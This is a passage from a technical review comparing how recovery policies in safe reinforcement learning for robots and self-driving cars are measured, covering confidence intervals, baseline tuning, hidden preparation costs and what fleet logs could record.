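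Changes in road surface may be the hardest problem for all of these systems. When Lee and Kong reduced friction by a further 20% without retraining their oversteer policy, its success rate fell from 81.8% to 37%, because even full steering into the skid no longer produced enough sideways force. Ilie and colleagues tested their car with only one combination of tyres and floor.

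## Comparing the recovery figures, and what deployment data can add

The recovery rates are not directly comparable because each study divided by a different total. The small car recovered from half of its hard skids. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, the edited policy (RPE) succeeded in 48% of the scenarios where the original had failed. On the simulated Ant robot, 91% of interventions ended without a fall.

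| Study | Safe outcome | Counted over | Safety result | Task result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical robot | No contact with obstacles | All online training | Success-to-violation ratio 3 times the next best | Part of the ratio | Yes |
| *SEVI*, USB plug | No forbidden contact or excessive force | Three-hour training session | 15 unsafe events instead of 35 | Final success 83% instead of 68% | Yes |
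| Li and colleagues, FARL | No failure that needs a person | Steps in 50 episodes | 73.1% fewer failure steps | Final return 9% higher, from a higher start | Yes |
| *SafeExplorer*, Ant | Return to the safe region without a fall | Interventions | 91.3% of 16,366 | Reward 2,698 instead of 259 | No |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Gaussian process shield | No violation | Episodes at the end of training | No violations on ten tasks | Best reward on some tasks, a fifth of a rival's on one | No |
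| Goodall and Belardinelli, model-free *RECREG*, Pacman | No broken rule | Last 100 training episodes | 89.4% safe, 99% required | Reward 0.91 out of about 1 | No |
| Li and colleagues, Recovery RL at a junction | No collision, car stays on the road | Drives | Violations in 15.0% | 43.0% completed, 42.0% frozen | No |
| Guan and Li, RPE | No collision, car stays on the drivable area | Scenarios | 117 of 244 repaired, 13 new failures | Scores within 0.5 points where the original was safe | No |
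| Ilie and colleagues, simulated car | Seven conditions met at one moment | Starts in a skid | 109 of 294 | Not measured | No |
| Ilie and colleagues, small car | The same seven conditions | Runs from three skids | 30 of 30, 28 of 29, 15 of 30 | Not measured | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, GR00T | Original task completed after a failure | Starts after a failure | 21.2% instead of 17.8% | Ordinary success within 1 point | No |

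### Three results from one system

Suppose a driving policy would crash in 100 of 1,000 test drives. A safety switch fires in 90 of those drives and also raises 210 false alarms. The recovery policy prevents 60 of the 90 crashes, but causes 10 new ones during the false alarms. This one system has three different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate per intervention | (60 + 200) of 300 | 87% |
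| Share of failures repaired | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Drop in violations | From 100 to 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 | 50% |

The recovery rate covers only what happens after the switch fires, so harmless false alarms raise it and missed alarms don't affect it. The repair share is the fraction of known failures that the system fixes, so it leaves out crashes the system causes. The drop in violations includes every crash, but during training it also reflects how well the task policy learns to avoid violations.

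That last effect is large enough to change a ranking. In *SafeExplorer*, the recovery policy succeeded in 97.0% of interventions on the robot dog Go1 and 91.3% on Ant, but training falls dropped 43-fold on Ant and only 21-fold on Go1.

Daneshmand and colleagues also measured safety and task performance together by counting falls before the reward reached a set level and stayed there. A run that never reached the level counted as unsolved. On Ant, *SafeExplorer* reached a reward of 2,250 in all ten runs, while none of the five main comparison methods reached it in any. On HalfCheetah, a Lagrangian method reached the lowest level, 2,400, in all ten runs, typically after one fall, while *SafeExplorer* reached it in nine, typically after eight. A penalty may therefore lead to fewer falls than a recovery policy on an undemanding task.

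The field has no such common measure. Liu and colleagues present their September 2026 benchmark as the first dedicated to failure recovery in manipulation. Ilie and colleagues write that their recovery rates are "not intrinsically meaningful" because they chose the range of skids themselves. They say the rates are useful only for comparing controllers from the same starting conditions.

### What 30 runs can establish

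A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a small number of trials. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ the number of runs, and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The small car recovered from the hard skid in 15 of 30 runs, so $\hat p=0.5$. The formula gives $(0.564\pm0.190)/1.128$, or about 33 to 67%.

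The policy recovered from the easy skid in all 30 runs. The Wilson formula gives a range of $(1.064\pm0.064)/1.128$, or about 89 to 100%, for its recovery rate, so it could still fail in about one run out of nine. The usual textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, doesn't work here because it gives a range of exactly 100 to 100%, which would mean that 30 runs had ruled out any failure. The conventional Stanley controller recovered from the same skid in 21 of 30 runs, which gives a range of 52 to 83%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the policy's advantage is clear even from the easy skid.

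These intervals assume that the runs are independent repetitions of one test, but the skids on the real car varied considerably. The easy skid had a median yaw rate of 45° per second, but in a quarter of its runs the car rotated at 100° per second or more, faster than in a typical medium-skid run. Some of this spread may be measurement noise, because the yaw rate came from small changes in the car's measured position. Ilie and colleagues also note that the car's behaviour changes with battery level and tyre wear. The intervals also cannot show how another trained policy, car or floor would perform.

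### Few training runs and borrowed baselines

Reinforcement learning results also depend on chance during training, because two runs with identical settings can produce very different policies. Testing one policy more often doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Guan and Li calculated error bars by resampling their 1,708 scenarios 10,000 times, which measures how much the results depend on the choice of scenarios but not how much they would differ after a second training run.

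With only three hardware sessions per method, the 95% interval for *SEVI*'s reduction in unsafe events is roughly 12 to 28 per session. The whole interval is above zero, so the improvement is convincing, but its size is uncertain.

The junction result for Recovery RL is much weaker evidence. Its success rate has a standard deviation of 14.3 points. If that is the spread between the three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average success rate is about 7 to 79%.

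Ten runs can still be too few when an occasional run goes badly wrong. In *SafeExplorer*, an adapted version of Recovery RL averaged 1,298 falls on HalfCheetah in the main experiment and 2,852 in a later one, even though both experiments used ten runs and the same safe-region setting. Five runs can also overstate performance. One version of *SafeExplorer* without imitation earned a reward of 3,870 on HalfCheetah in five runs but 2,608 in ten.

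Researchers usually tune the methods they compare against, but may give their own more attention. Daneshmand and colleagues tested how much this mattered by trying three values of one setting for each of two rival recovery methods. Doubling the largest safe region more than doubled the reward of their version of Recovery RL on HalfCheetah, from 1,500 to 3,544. No tuned rival matched SafeExplorer on both falls and reward. On Go1, however, the best tuned rival averaged 1,566 falls against SafeExplorer's 830, and the difference could be due to chance. Ilie and colleagues tuned the Stanley controller by experiment but don't report how much other settings would have changed its results.

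These comparisons also use the name "Recovery RL" for different systems. For example, the FARL experiment takes only the type of critic from the original method, while *SafeExplorer* keeps the relabelling of actions but omits the learned critic. This makes it impossible to rank the newer methods by how far each beats Recovery RL.

### Costs outside the success rate

Most of these studies start counting accidents when the task policy starts training. By then, people or scripts may have done a lot of work to prepare the recovery system.

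| Cost | Examples |
|---|---|
| Staged failures | 649 steps with a violation on the surgical robot; 40 to 80 recorded runs per task for FARL |
| Demonstrations | 200 recoveries and 50 successful insertions for the USB task; 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task for FARL, including staged failures |
| Pretraining the recovery controller | 17,723 falls for Ant; about 20 days of simulated driving for the skidding car, including racing |
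| Computing delay | 2.6 milliseconds for *SEVI*'s critic; 22 on average for the junction study's own method; 1.7 seconds for the Gaussian process shield |
| Time under intervention | 27.6% of Ant's training steps; 39% of the time in RPE's originally unsafe scenarios |

Preparing a recovery method can cause more failures than the method avoids in one training session. On the USB task, *SEVI* had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than a learner without a recovery policy. But Shithil and Liu used 50 failed recordings to set the two thresholds, in addition to those used to train the critic. If those 50 failures happened on the real arm, it would take two sessions to avoid more than that.

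The pretraining figure for Ant also leaves out some falls. Daneshmand and colleagues trained Ant's recovery controller for three million steps but used the version from two million, and the figure of 17,723 falls covers only the first two million. On a physical robot, the later falls would cause damage too.

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the danger develops. The junction study's own method sometimes took almost 60 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.2 m. The Gaussian process shield needed 1.7 seconds in a runtime test, during which the same car would travel 34 m, farther than the 25 m it needs to stop. Li and colleagues measured their times with a server processor and a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car's onboard computer might take longer.

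Recovery doesn't always slow the task down. In representative USB sessions, one for each method, the arm needed 7.6 seconds per insertion after 175 minutes of training with *SEVI*, compared with 11.4 seconds with the ordinary critic. Fewer interruptions and a better task policy could both have contributed to the difference.

RPE intervened for 1.2% of the time in originally safe scenarios and 39% of the time in unsafe ones, which averages to about 7% of the whole test if all scenarios lasted equally long. That average depends on the mix of scenarios, so the same recovery system would intervene less of the time in a car that met danger less often.

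### What a fleet could measure

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the skids, obstacles and failures. A deployed fleet encounters dangers in their real-world proportions, and can record enough of them to measure a high recovery rate. If all $n$ takeovers succeed, the lower end of the Wilson interval is $n/(n+3.84)$. It reaches 99% after about 380 takeovers and 99.9% after about 3,840.

Crash rates can't replace such a count, because they measure the whole system. Suppose a fleet needs to recover once every 1,000 km and fails 10% of the time, so it crashes once every 10,000 km. After an update, it drives more carefully and needs to recover only once every 10,000 km, but it now fails half the time, so it crashes once every 20,000 km. The crash rate has halved, while the recovery rate has fallen from 90% to 50%. Better sensors or easier routes could hide a weak recovery policy in the same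 way.

To calculate a recovery rate, an operator would have to record every takeover, what triggered it, how it ended, and whether the ordinary driving policy could safely continue. Replaying those moments in simulation without the takeover would help identify false alarms, although the result would depend on how realistically the other simulated drivers reacted.

The record also has to continue after the car stops. When a driverless car can't continue a trip, it falls back to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. But a car that stops in a live lane can block an ambulance, and moving out of the lane can be worse.

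In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. In its November recall report to NHTSA, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and moved the car out of traffic when it should have kept it still. Such a manoeuvre could have been logged as a success if the only criterion was whether the car left the traffic lane. The recall concerned collision-detection software, so the case shows a danger of fallback manoeuvres in general and is not evidence about learned recovery.

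Nuro's CIMRL is a clearer example because it includes a recovery policy trained by reinforcement learning. But Booher and colleagues don't report how often that policy took over on public roads or how those takeovers ended, so the road tests provide no recovery rate.

Factories would need to keep similar records for robot arms. A count of protective stops shows how often an arm halted, but not whether it freed itself, damaged the part or waited for a person. For an arm that presses a plug against a socket, the log would also need to include the contact force after the stop.
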